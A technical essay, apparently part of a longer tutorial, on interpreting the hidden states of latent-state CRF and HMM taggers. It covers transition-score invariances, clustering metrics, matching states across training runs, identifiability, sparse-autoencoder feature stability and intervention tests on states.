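Capital letters are an imprecise clue to where a name begins. In "Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits", the first word has a capital, but so do four of the other six. A state that fires on capitalised words would therefore find the start of nearly every name but have poor precision. It could still score fairly well if it also responded to something else, such as word length. Testing the state on capitalised words only, and again on headlines written entirely in capitals, would show how much it depends on capitals.

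Position in the sentence matters because many names open a sentence. Suppose 60 of the 200 organisations do, and state 392 fires on the first token of 57 of these and 93 of the other 140. Its recall is 95% at the start of a sentence and 66% elsewhere, compared with 75% overall. The state therefore detects more than sentence openings, but its recall differs greatly by position. Repetition can also inflate the figures. If "United Nations" accounts for a third of the hits, the test should also count each distinct name once.

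### Why raw transition scores can mislead

A start state should usually follow a token outside the name and lead to another token inside it. It is tempting to check this by looking up the scores in the transition table, but many different tables describe the same model. Choose any number $c(i)$ for each state and change the scores to

$$\psi'_{zz}(i,j) = \psi_{zz}(i,j) + c(i) - c(j)$$

Along a path, the number added on leaving each state cancels the number subtracted on entering it. Only the two ends of the path remain:

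$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big[c(z_t) - c(z_{t+1})\big] = c(z_1) - c(z_T)$$

If the model has separate scores for the first and last states of a sentence, those scores can cancel this difference, so every probability stays the same.

For example, take a path from an O state to a start state, then to an end state and back to the O state. Let $c$ be −4 for the start state and 0 for the others:

| Transition | Original score | Changed score |
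|---|---|---|
| O to start | 0 | 4 |
| Start to end | 3 | −1 |
| End to O | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

The step from start to end has the highest of the three scores in the original table and the lowest in the changed table. Someone who looked only at that score would reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Such a change can raise the table's rank by as much as two, so a tagger limited to rank 16 could not always store the changed table. Both tables still give the same probabilities, so the stored scores are no more meaningful than the changed ones.

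This also affects Thai and colleagues' claim that the 2017 transition table has a block structure that gives the model its long-range memory. If $c$ has one value for all of one label's states and another value for all of a second label's states, the change adds the same amount to every score from the first label's states to the second's. A picture of the table can therefore gain or lose contrast between labels with no change in the model. The scores within a single label's block don't change, so patterns there are safer to interpret.

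### Why pictures of state vectors need care

The vectors behind a low-rank table have an ambiguity of their own. If $G$ is any invertible matrix, multiplying $U$ by $G$ and $V$ by the transpose of its inverse gives

$$(UG)\big(V(G^{-1})^\top\big)^\top = U G G^{-1} V^\top = UV^\top$$

The transition scores are the same, but the distances between the vectors can change enough to alter which states are closest. Suppose three states have the predecessor vectors (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3). The first is at a distance of 1 from the second and 2 from the third. If we multiply the first coordinate of each vector by 4 and divide the second by 4, and do the reverse to the successor vectors, the first state is then 4 away from the second and 0.5 from the third.

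This matters for the 2018 plot of the nursing-record labels. Thai and colleagues made it with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane and tries to keep near neighbours together. If the label vectors come from $U$ or $V$, their neighbours depend partly on which of the equivalent versions training happened to reach.

Plain gradient descent with small steps somewhat restricts the choice. It hardly changes the difference $U^\top U - V^\top V$, so it can't stretch one matrix and shrink the other without limit. The 2018 model was trained this way, but the 2017 model used Adam, which scales each parameter's step separately and gives no such guarantee.

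A better comparison uses the rows of $UV^\top$, which don't depend on $G$. Subtracting the average of each row and each column also removes the effect of $c$. Two states with similar rows after this step respond similarly to what comes next.

### Counting transitions instead

Even a corrected table shows only what the transitions favour. A transition with a high score may almost never occur because the token scores rule it out. The expected number of times that the model moves from state $i$ to state $j$ in a text takes both into account. With the forward and backward totals, it is

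$$N_{ij} = \sum_{x} \sum_{t} \frac{\alpha_t(i)\; e^{\psi_{zz}(i,j)}\; e^{\psi_{zf}(f_{t+1},\,j)}\; \beta_{t+1}(j)}{Z(x)}$$

where the first sum covers the sentences of the text. These are sums of probabilities, so they are the same for all the equivalent tables and vectors.

Computing the counts takes little extra programming, because they are already part of the gradient used in training. In their 2018 code, Thai and colleagues wrote only the forward pass and used PyTorch, a software library, to compute the derivatives automatically. The same code can return the counts if it differentiates $\log Z$ with respect to the full table $UV^\top$ instead of $U$ and $V$.

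In the invented example, state 392 would fire 180 times on the best path. Of these firings, 57 open a sentence, 93 follow a token outside the name and 30 follow another token of the same name. The name continues after 177 of them (98%) and ends after 3. The baseline is 60%, because 300 of all 500 tokens are followed by another token of the same name. If state 445 marks the end of a name, state 392 should also often lead straight to it in the 120 two-word names.

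Counts only describe how the model used its states on one text. Finding out whether the tagger would draw different boundaries without state 392 requires changing that state and observing the output.

### Phrase separation in a recurrent network

Researchers have also found signs of phrase boundaries in networks trained without labels for them. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for exploring recurrent networks, where a "hidden state" means one number in a long vector and many can be high at once. The user marks a stretch of text, and the tool selects the numbers that stay above a threshold throughout it. It then searches the data for other stretches with a similar pattern.

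Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a network with 650 hidden states per layer, which they had trained to predict the next word of newspaper text. When they marked the noun phrase "a very marked improvement" and required the selected numbers to drop at its last word, the matches were all noun phrases. When they started from "has invited", they found verb phrases. They note that the tool can't confirm a hypothesis, so they ran a separate check, recording which numbers were high throughout each annotated phrase. In a two-dimensional summary of these patterns, noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups.

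That check is good evidence that the network distinguishes the two kinds of phrase, but weaker evidence about boundaries, because the annotations had already fixed where each phrase began and ended. Strobelt and colleagues also found that single hidden states rarely had a clear meaning in text, apart from a few for quotation marks, brackets and commas. But in a network trained on song chords, some single states switched on at the beginning of a familiar progression and off when it resolved.

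### Networks with built-in boundary detectors

Other designs include explicit boundary detectors. Chung, Ahn and Bengio (2016), in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a three-layer network that predicts the next character of a text. The first two layers each have a detector that is either on or off at every character. When a detector turns on, its layer passes a summary of the current segment to the layer above and then resets. Otherwise, the layer above stays unchanged. The training data contain no labels for where segments end.

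In Chung and colleagues' examples, the first detector tends to turn on at a space or just after one. It also turns on within words, as between "tele" and "phone". The second detector produces longer segments, such as "consumers may" and "want to move their telephones a". Chung and colleagues call these boundaries reasonable, but the final "a" in the second example belongs to the next phrase, "a little closer".

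When Kádár, Chrupała and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM*, ran code from the original team, they could not reproduce this segmentation. They also varied parts of the design and recorded how often each detector was on. The scores are bits per character on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, and lower is better:

| Version | Bits per character | First detector on | Second detector on |
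|---|---|---|---|
| Default slope of 0.5 | 1.27 | 42% | 9% |
| Slope of 0.25 | 1.27 | 31% | 21% |
| Simpler output layer | 1.25 | 64% | 31% |
| No detectors, simpler output layer | 1.26 | – | – |

The slope controls how sharply a detector's input turns it on during training. Halving the slope left the score unchanged, but the second detector fired more than twice as often. In the best version, the first detector was on for 64% of characters. Spaces make up about a sixth of English text, so even a detector that fired on every space and the letter after it would be on for only about a third of characters. An ordinary network with no detectors did almost as well, so a good score did not require detecting word boundaries.

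*Recurrent Neural Networks with Mixed Hierarchical Structures for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a similar design that groups words into phrases. In randomly chosen documents, the learned boundaries often matched manual annotations at conjunctions, but the network also split "Every 10 months" into three phrases. Agreement at conjunctions is a form of recall, and it means little without knowing how often the network places boundaries at other words.

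### Learned chunks in recent language models

Most language models read text that a separate program, the tokenizer, has already cut into pieces. Some recent models read raw bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and learn where to cut. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced one called H-Net. For each byte, it compares a vector $q_t$ with the previous byte's vector $k_{t-1}$ and computes

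$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{q_t \cdot k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t \rVert\, \lVert k_{t-1} \rVert}\right)$$

A new chunk begins if $p_t$ is at least 0.5, which happens when the two vectors point in sufficiently different directions. An extra training term keeps the number of chunks near a chosen target.

With one level of chunking, H-Net placed most boundaries at spaces. With two, the second level often grouped words together, as in "the backbone" and "such as". When Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces from an example, the model still often cut between words. Removing spaces takes away the most obvious cue, just as using text in capitals does when testing a tagger's start state. But like most of the evidence on what H-Net's boundaries mean, this result comes from selected examples. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) shows less favourable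 ones, in which an H-Net with 1.3 billion parameters splits "checking" after "ch" and cuts "model" into three chunks. The paper's own method adapts the chunking rate and keeps both words whole.

*Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (2026) compares two models' boundaries over a whole text by labelling each byte as a boundary or not and defining the divergence between the models as $1 - F_1$. By this measure, the firings of state 392 in the invented example have a divergence of 0.21 from the true starts of the names. The paper found that Bolmo, a byte-level model converted from one with a tokenizer, places its boundaries almost exactly where the old tokenizer did. Such boundaries give little evidence of what a model learns without being taught where boundaries go, and the same would be true of a start state in a tagger trained on BIO labels.

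Another measure tests whether boundaries fall where the text is hard to predict. In *SOMBRERO*, Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026) divide the average surprisal of the next byte at chunk starts by the average over all positions. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the byte that came next. A ratio of 1 means that the next byte is, on average, as hard to predict at chunk starts as elsewhere. To check whether a ratio could arise by chance, Neitemeier and colleagues slide all the boundaries along the text together, keeping the spacing between them, and recompute the ratio.

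For H-Net with about a billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.19, yet it was more than 30 standard deviations above the chance average, so a result can be far beyond chance and still describe a weak tendency. The paper's own model, SOMBRERO, has a training term that pushes boundaries towards bytes that are hard to predict, and its ratio was 3.04. At this size it also predicted text better than H-Net, with 0.657 bits per byte against 0.670.

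The advantage disappeared in models with 2.19 billion parameters, where H-Net scored 0.6126 bits per byte and SOMBRERO 0.6128. Their ratios still differed widely, at 2.0 and 3.1. As with the older character models, models that performed almost equally well had quite different boundaries. The 2017 tagger's gain in F1 is therefore no substitute for counting how often states 257, 272, 392 and 445 fire on the first and last tokens of names.

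## Scoring states against known categories and across training runs

Thai and colleagues describe about eleven of the 512 states, or 2%, in their largest 2017 tagger. A researcher can judge the full set of states by comparing each one with categories that people have already assigned to the same tokens, such as parts of speech, or with the states from a second training run. Either comparison starts with a table of how often each state coincides with each category or each state from the other run.

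### Four ways to score one table

Suppose a text has 50 nouns, 30 verbs and 20 determiners, and a model with four states divides them like this:

| State | Nouns | Verbs | Determiners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Many-to-one accuracy is the share of tokens tagged correctly when each state is assigned the tag it most often coincides with. States 1 and 2 are both assigned the noun tag, so the score is (24 + 20 + 24 + 20)/100, or 0.88.

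One-to-one accuracy allows only one state per tag. The usual procedure finds the largest count in the table, pairs its state with its tag, removes both and repeats. State 1 becomes the noun state, and state 2 gets no tag because all three already belong to other states. Its 20 tokens count as errors, although all of them are nouns, and the score drops to 0.68.

The other two measures need no pairing. They use entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a category, here in bits:

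$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t)$$

The entropy is 1.49 bits for the tags, $H(T)$, and 1.97 for the states, $H(Y)$. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about a token's tag that remains once its state is known. It is 0.43 bits, all of it from states 1 and 3. In the other direction, $H(Y \mid T)$ is 0.92 bits, mostly because a noun can be in any of three states. Variation of information (VI) is the sum of the two:

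$$VI = H(T \mid Y) + H(Y \mid T) = 1.35$$

It is zero only if the states and the tags divide the tokens in exactly the same way.

Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, turn the same quantities into scores between 0 and 1. Homogeneity is high if each state contains tokens of a single tag, and completeness is high if each tag's tokens are all in a single state:

$$h = 1 - \frac{H(T \mid Y)}{H(T)} = 0.71 \qquad c = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid T)}{H(Y)} = 0.53$$

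V-measure is their harmonic mean, 0.61 in this example. Dividing the same 100 tokens more coarsely or more finely shows how the measures differ:

| Division | Many-to-one | One-to-one | VI | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens in one state | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 0 |
| States 1 and 2 merged | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Four states | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.35 | 0.61 |
| A separate state for every token | 1.00 | 0.03 | 5.16 | 0.37 |

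Splitting a state can never lower many-to-one accuracy. If a state with $a_t + b_t$ tokens of each tag $t$ splits into one state with $a_t$ and another with $b_t$, then

$$\max_t a_t + \max_t b_t \;\ge\; \max_t\,(a_t + b_t)$$

Even splitting a state at random can raise the score, because small groups of tokens have uneven mixes of tags by chance, and a model with a separate state for every token gets a perfect score of 1. One remedy is to choose the tag for each state on one part of the text and compute the accuracy on another.

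The other measures have weaknesses too. One-to-one accuracy ignores the contents of unpaired states. Rosenberg and Hirschberg describe two clusterings that get the same score on a pairing-based measure, although the small unpaired clusters are mixed in one and pure in the other. V-measure scores them 0.30 and 0.41. The possible range of VI grows with the number of tokens, so its values are hard to compare between texts.

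Homogeneity and completeness are more useful for interpreting states when reported separately than when combined. Low homogeneity means a state's name fits only some of its tokens, and low completeness means other states could have the same name. Low completeness isn't a fault in a tagger with 64 states per label, because the tagger is designed to divide its labels. The same trade-off occurs in research on how children learn word classes. Dickson (2023), in *Review of Unsupervised POS Tagging and Its Implications on Language Acquisition*, describes a method that groups all the words found between the same two neighbours. In English speech to children, the method's groups are very accurate, but it splits nouns and verbs into many small groups instead of a few large ones.

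The categories should also be ones that the training labels don't already contain. Every state of the 2017 tagger belongs to one label's block, so the tagger's many-to-one accuracy against the eight labels is at least as high as its ordinary accuracy per token, no matter how the states divide each block. To score how the states divide person names, a researcher would need a text with first names, surnames and particles marked.

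### Hidden Markov models trained without labels

An HMM trained only on words has no such blocks, so any match with human categories must come from the text. Johnson (2007), in *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, trained HMMs on the *Wall Street Journal* text of the Penn Treebank, assigned each word in it to a state, and compared the states with the treebank's part-of-speech tags.

Johnson ran the standard training method for HMMs, known as expectation-maximisation (EM), for 1,000 rounds from each of ten random starting points, which took about two and a half days per run. Johnson also tried two Bayesian methods, which add a prior preference for certain kinds of model. Variational Bayes approximates the distribution of the model's probabilities given the text, and Gibbs sampling repeatedly redraws each word's state given all the others. In both, a smaller prior parameter means a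 stronger preference for states that produce few different words. The scores are averages over runs:

| Method | States | Prior parameter for words | One-to-one | Many-to-one | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 10 | – | 0.41 | 0.43 | 4.32 |
| EM | 25 | – | 0.46 | 0.56 | 4.23 |
| EM | 40 | – | 0.42 | 0.60 | 4.37 |
| EM | 50 | – | 0.40 | 0.62 | 4.46 |
| Variational Bayes | 50 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 4.28 |
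| Variational Bayes | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 4.63 |
| Gibbs sampling | 50 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 5.45 |
| Gibbs sampling | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 5.73 |

The best method depends on the measure. EM with 50 states has the highest many-to-one accuracy but middling one-to-one accuracy. As the number of states grows from 10 to 50, EM's many-to-one accuracy rises at every step, while its one-to-one accuracy peaks at 25 states and then falls.

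Johnson's explanation is that EM gives the states fairly similar numbers of tokens, although parts of speech vary widely in frequency. Six of the treebank's tags cover more than 55% of the tokens. If 50 states had equal shares, those six tags would need about 27 states. Many-to-one accuracy doesn't penalise this, but under one-to-one accuracy only six of those states can be matched to the right tags, and the rest are counted as errors or matched to the wrong tags.

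With a prior parameter of 0.1, variational Bayes leaves some states unused and makes the states about as uneven in size as the tags. This raises one-to-one accuracy to 0.47. Training EM with 25 states does almost as well, but then the rarer tags can't have their own states. Gibbs sampling was still improving its fit to the text after 50,000 rounds, so its low scores may partly reflect too little training.

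The one-to-one accuracy of EM with 50 states also varied between runs, from 0.38 to 0.45, depending only on the random starting values. That gap is as large as the average improvement from EM to the best variational Bayes setting, so a comparison based on one run of each could easily have reversed the result. Stopping early would also have been misleading, because accuracy often fell after the first few rounds and recovered after about 100. Johnson saw changes of around five points even after several hundred rounds.

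Johnson also found that choosing each word's most probable state almost always gave better scores than using the best path. For models trained for 50 rounds or fewer, the difference was often more than five points. A comparison of two models therefore has to use the same method for both.

### Better starting values and later results

A good starting point can overcome much of EM's weakness. In *EM Can Find Pretty Good HMM POS-Taggers (When Given a Good Start)*, Goldberg, Adler and Elhadad (2008) gave the learner a dictionary of the tags each word can have and, before training the HMM, estimated how probable each of those tags was. To do this, they repeatedly gave each context, such as the two neighbouring words, the average tag probabilities of the words that occur in it, and then gave each word the average of its contexts. They also used word endings as contexts.

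With a full dictionary and 17 tags, the estimated starting values raised accuracy on English news text from 88.7% to 93.3%. With 46 tags, they raised it from 88.3% to 91.4%. With 17 tags and a dictionary of only 1,249 words, the gain was larger, from 79.6% to 86.4%.

This was an easier task than Johnson's because the dictionary names the states in advance and rules out most wrong tags for the words it lists. With the full dictionary, EM reached 88.7% accuracy even from uniform starting values. The result shows that EM can refine categories well if it starts near them, but not that it would find them on its own.

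Some plausible hints didn't help. For Hebrew, Goldberg and colleagues wrote four rules about which tags can't follow each other. The rules alone raised accuracy on full word analysis from 85.5% to 85.8%, but when added to the best estimated starting values for words, they lowered it from 88.0% to 87.1%. About 5% of the sentences in the corpus broke the rules.

Methods that find parts of speech without a dictionary also improved. The Association for Computational Linguistics' web page *POS Induction (State of the art)* lists many-to-one scores of 71.2% for a 2003 method that also uses word endings, 76.1% for one from 2010 and 80.2% for one from 2012. But Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010) point out in *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction* that researchers don't agree on how to evaluate such methods, which makes comparisons difficult.

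A more recent system avoids having to name states by transferring tags from one language to another. *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Monolingual Corpora Only* (2026) reports more than 60% accuracy in every language tested, and 89.5% and 92.0% in two of them, without training on translated sentences. Because the transferred tags already have names, these scores are not evidence that unnamed states would match parts of speech.

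### Matching the states of two runs

A state could match a human category well in one run and have no counterpart in the next. Comparing state numbers across runs can't reveal this because the numbering is arbitrary. An HMM with $r$ states has $r!$ numberings that give the same probabilities. In the 2017 tagger, states can swap numbers only within a block, but a block of 64 states has 64! numberings, or about $10^{89}$.

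To compare two runs, a researcher can apply both models to the same text and count the tokens on which each pair of states fires. Suppose two runs divide the 100 tokens of a small block among three states each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| A2 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

If we match the largest count first, we pair A1 with B1, which leaves B2 for A2, and the runs agree on only 47 tokens (30 + 2 + 15). If we instead pair A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, they agree on 68 (25 + 28 + 15).

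The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. It turns each count into a cost, here by subtracting it from 30, the largest count. It then subtracts the smallest cost in each row from that whole row, and does the same for each column. Every pairing uses each row and each column exactly once, so these subtractions lower the cost of all pairings by the same amount and don't change which one is best. The remaining costs are:

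| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| A2 | 0 | 21 | 28 |
| A3 | 15 | 10 | 0 |

The pairs A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3 all have a cost of zero. Since no cost is negative, no other pairing can have a lower total cost. In larger tables, the first zeros may not allow a complete pairing, so the algorithm keeps making the same kind of adjustment until one is possible.

Only A3 has an exact counterpart in the second run. A1 and A2 together cover the same 85 tokens as B1 and B2 together, but the two runs divide those tokens differently. Separate names for A1 and A2 would therefore not carry over to the second run, although a name for the two combined would.

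For a latent-state CRF, states should be matched across runs only within each label's block, so that agreement about the labels doesn't inflate the result. The matching should use the tokens each state fires on instead of the learned state vectors, which can differ between models that give the same probabilities. Because matching picks the best of many pairings, even two random divisions of the tokens will show some agreement. Shuffling one run's states among the tokens of each block and matching again gives a baseline for this chance agreement.

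Similar scores do not show that two runs found the same categories. Petrov and colleagues printed the subcategories of only one split grammar because, they wrote, all their grammars were very similar. Over four runs, the variance was 0.024 for F1 scores and 0.32 for the number of splits. They compared the F1 variance with a "deviation" of 0.43 in earlier work by Matsuzaki and colleagues. If 0.43 is a standard deviation, the comparable figure is the square root of 0.024, or 0.15. That is about a third of 0.43, while the variance is about an eighteenth.

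Two grammars could both have sixteen subcategories of proper nouns and parse equally well, yet divide the nouns differently. Grammars trained this way from different random starts do differ considerably in their subcategories, and eight of them combined parse better than any one alone, as we would expect if they had learned partly different distinctions.

Petrov and colleagues also found that F1 varied less between runs as the grammars grew. A small grammar can represent only some of the useful distinctions, so its score depends on which ones training finds first. A large grammar has room for all the important distinctions, so its score can be stable even if the remaining subcategories are arbitrary.

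In their 2017 paper, Thai and colleagues show states from a single model and don't compare them with states from another run. A second tagger might well separate first names from surnames again, but it is less clear whether it would group the particles "Van", "De" and "Della" in one state or divide them among several.

### When the data determine an HMM's states

The related question of whether two different HMMs can give the same probabilities to every sequence of observations has a mathematical answer. If they can, even unlimited data could not show which model's states are right.

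Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, give a new proof of a result that Petrie published almost 40 years earlier. If the number of states is known, the exact probabilities of the observations determine the tables of almost every HMM, apart from the numbering of the states. The exceptions have measure zero, so a model with randomly chosen probabilities has no chance of being one.

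Allman and colleagues also show how long a stretch of observations is enough. For $r$ states and $\kappa$ possible observations, it is $2k+1$ consecutive observations, where $k$ satisfies

$$\binom{k + \kappa - 1}{\kappa - 1} \ge r$$

Stamp's tree-ring model has two states and three ring sizes, so $k = 1$ is enough, and the probabilities of all three-year sequences determine the model. Three consecutive words are also enough for any HMM with at least as many vocabulary words as states. An HMM with 512 states over 27 letters and spaces would need seven characters.

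The tree rings also provide an example of an exception. Suppose that every year is hot or cold with equal probability, whatever the year before was like. The rings are then independent draws from the average of the two states' tables:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hot year | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Original cold year | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Alternative hot year | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
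| Alternative cold year | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average of either pair | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

No number of tree rings could distinguish the original pair from the alternative. The states in Stamp's model are recoverable because each year's state depends on the previous year's.

Petrie's theorem on when a model can be recovered requires an invertible transition table. The low-rank HMMs of Chiu and colleagues are designed with transition tables that aren't invertible, so the theorem doesn't cover them, though this doesn't prove that their states are ambiguous. The theorem also doesn't cover the 2017 tagger, a CRF whose transition scores can change without affecting any probability.

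Even for ordinary HMMs, the theorem removes only one possible reason for two training runs to disagree, so it doesn't guarantee that they will agree. It assumes that the exact probabilities are known and that an HMM with the given number of states produced them. Real text is finite, so it gives only estimates of those probabilities, and it wasn't generated by such an HMM. EM can also stop at different local optima, as Johnson's runs illustrate.

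### Features that reappear in sparse autoencoders

Researchers have studied agreement between runs more thoroughly for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's activations, the numbers it computes for each token, from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Like a tagger's hidden states, the features are numbered arbitrarily, and people name them from the tokens on which they are active. Unlike hidden states, several features can be active on the same token.

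Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Each feature has one vector for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activations. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between two runs, once for each kind of vector. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

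Two training runs shared 42% of 32,768 features in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B, a much larger one. Across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower with larger dictionaries and higher with longer training. An older design, which penalises the total activation of the features instead of allowing a fixed number of active features, was more stable across runs.

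Many features without a counterpart were easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active, but the feature's partner in the other run was almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.10. A description can therefore accurately predict where a feature is active on new text even if another run would not have that feature.

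Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of the language model GPT-2, and counted how often each feature of one run had a close match in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 9.8% were unstable, with matches in at most 5%. Features reappeared more often than in Paulo and Belrose's work, but the networks and dictionaries differ, and the test was less strict because it compared only the vectors used for rebuilding.

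Individual unstable features mattered little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features and measured how well the autoencoder could still rebuild the activations, and how well GPT-2 could predict the next token from the rebuilt activations. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower frequency. Unstable features also tended to track surface forms. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, against 11.3% for stable features, while "phrase" occurred in 4.1% of descriptions for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones.

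Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space across runs, so they were not just noise. Each run divided that region into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which some of the true features lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. The autoencoders recovered the plane but rarely the same features within it. States A1 and A2 in the matching example are a simple version of this, because different runs reproduce their combined set of tokens but not the division between them.

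With more training, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. The older design almost eliminated unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. On an untrained GPT-2, unstable features dominated.

A researcher could easily make the same kind of count for a tagger by training ten taggers from different starting values and recording, for each state, how many of the other nine contain a close match. Closeness can be measured by overlap, which is the number of tokens on which both states fire divided by the number on which at least one does. In the matching example, overlap is 1 for A3 and B3 but only 28/60, or 0.47, for A2 and B1. The researcher could then merge any state that has no close match with its neighbours in the block and check whether the larger group reappears.

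Some researchers also use agreement between runs to select good models. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) ranks parsers trained without labels by how often their trees exactly match those of the other runs, and keeps the top third. This assumes that poor models make different mistakes while good ones converge. But runs can also share a mistake, or a division that people misname. If ten letter models all put the space in the same state as "a" and "e", that state would be perfectly reproducible, but it would still be wrong to call it "vowels".

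## Testing whether a state does what its name says

A state can have an accurate name and reappear in every training run without affecting the tagger's output. To find out whether a state affects the output, a researcher has to alter something about it in the trained model, which is called an intervention, and see which labels change.

### What the chain guarantees

In a latent-state CRF, the input can affect the output only through the states on the best path. Every hidden state on that path supplies its token's label, which answers part of the question before any testing. In most neural networks, information can bypass any single component, so a component may follow a pattern in the text and still have no effect on the output.

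But every state in a block supplies the same label. Suppose the best path goes through state $a$ at token $t$, with state $h$ before it and state $k$ after it. Putting another state $b$ from the same block in its place leaves the label unchanged and alters the path's score by

$$\big[\psi_{zf}(f_t,b)-\psi_{zf}(f_t,a)\big]+\big[\psi_{zz}(h,b)-\psi_{zz}(h,a)\big]+\big[\psi_{zz}(b,k)-\psi_{zz}(a,k)\big]$$

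If all three brackets are zero for every token and every pair of neighbours, the two states are interchangeable. If only the first bracket varies, the states respond to different tokens but affect their neighbours in the same way. Choosing one over the other can change a neighbour's label only if their transitions differ. For state 192 of the 2017 tagger, the guarantee therefore covers "part of a person's name" but not "particle".

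### Four interventions on a particle state

The small model that showed how a second state can serve as memory is also convenient for trying out interventions. Its token scores were:

| | Particle state | Surname state | O state |
|---|---|---|---|
| "van" | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| "Miller" | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar word | −3 | 0 | 1 |

All transitions score 0 except particle to surname (3) and particle to O (−3). When "van" comes before an unfamiliar surname, the best path is particle then surname, which scores 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, so the tagger labels both words I-PER.

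The simplest intervention is to forbid a state and decode again, which means finding the best path without it. Here the new best path is O, O, with a score of 1, so both words lose their label. This shows that the model relied on the particle state, but not whether it needed the state to recognise "van" or to predict a surname after it. On a real text, the name is better supported if most of the changed labels are on particles and the words next to them. Changes elsewhere suggest that the name is too narrow. If nothing changes, the state may still matter, because a near-duplicate state can replace it. A researcher would have to forbid both to find out. Only sentences whose best path uses the forbidden state need decoding again, since removing other paths can't change which path is best.

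Merging two states tests whether the distinction between them matters. The merged state can take the log-sum-exp of their token scores, so that it still responds to every token that either of them did. Its transition scores can be the average of theirs, weighted by how often each state fires. If the particle state accounts for a tenth of the firings in its block, the merged state has a transition score of 0.27 to itself and −0.3 to O. The best path then labels "van" I-PER but the next word O, by 2.71 to 2.33, so the distinction between particles and surnames matters here. If merging two states changed no labels in a long text, there would be little reason to give them separate names.

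The third intervention leaves a state's token scores alone and replaces its outgoing transitions with the average of those of the other states in its block. Here the only other state is the surname state, whose outgoing transitions are all 0, so the particle state's become 0 too. The best path is now particle, O, with a score of 3. "Van" keeps its name label but the next word loses its own, so the particle state was passing information to the next word. Over all paths, the probability that the next word belongs to the name falls from 0.97 to 0.28. If forbidding a state changes labels but averaging its incoming and outgoing transitions does not, the state is only an extra detector.

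In a trained model, the averaged scores need a correction, because raising all of a state's outgoing scores by the same amount makes the model more likely to assign that state wherever another token follows, whatever that token is. The replacement should therefore keep the state's own average outgoing score and take from the other states only how their averaged scores vary around their mean. The result is then also the same for all equivalent transition tables of the same model. The small model does not need this correction because both states' outgoing scores already average zero.

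The last intervention is to force a state at one position and check whether the neighbouring labels change. Forcing the surname state on "van" leaves "van" labelled I-PER but changes the next word's label to O. The reverse test uses "Miller" before an unfamiliar word that isn't part of the name. Without forcing, the best path is surname then O, with a score of 3. Forcing the particle state on "Miller" makes the best path particle then surname, with a score of 0, and the next word's label becomes I-PER. The words and the label of "Miller" stay the same, so only the change of state can explain the difference.

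| Intervention | Best path | Score | "van" | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | particle, surname | 5 | I-PER | I-PER |
| Forbid the particle state | O, O | 1 | O | O |
| Merge the two states | merged, O | 2.71 | I-PER | O |
| Average the particle state's transitions | particle, O | 3 | I-PER | O |
| Force the surname state on "van" | surname, O | −2 | I-PER | O |

The name "particle" would be less credible if forcing that state left the next word's label unchanged, or if forcing any other rare state from the block had the same effect. All four tests need such a comparison with other states, preferably ones that fire about as often as the state being tested. Forcing is best tried first on tokens where two states nearly tie. Forcing the particle state on "Miller" produces a path that the model would hardly ever choose, so its behaviour there may reveal little about normal use.

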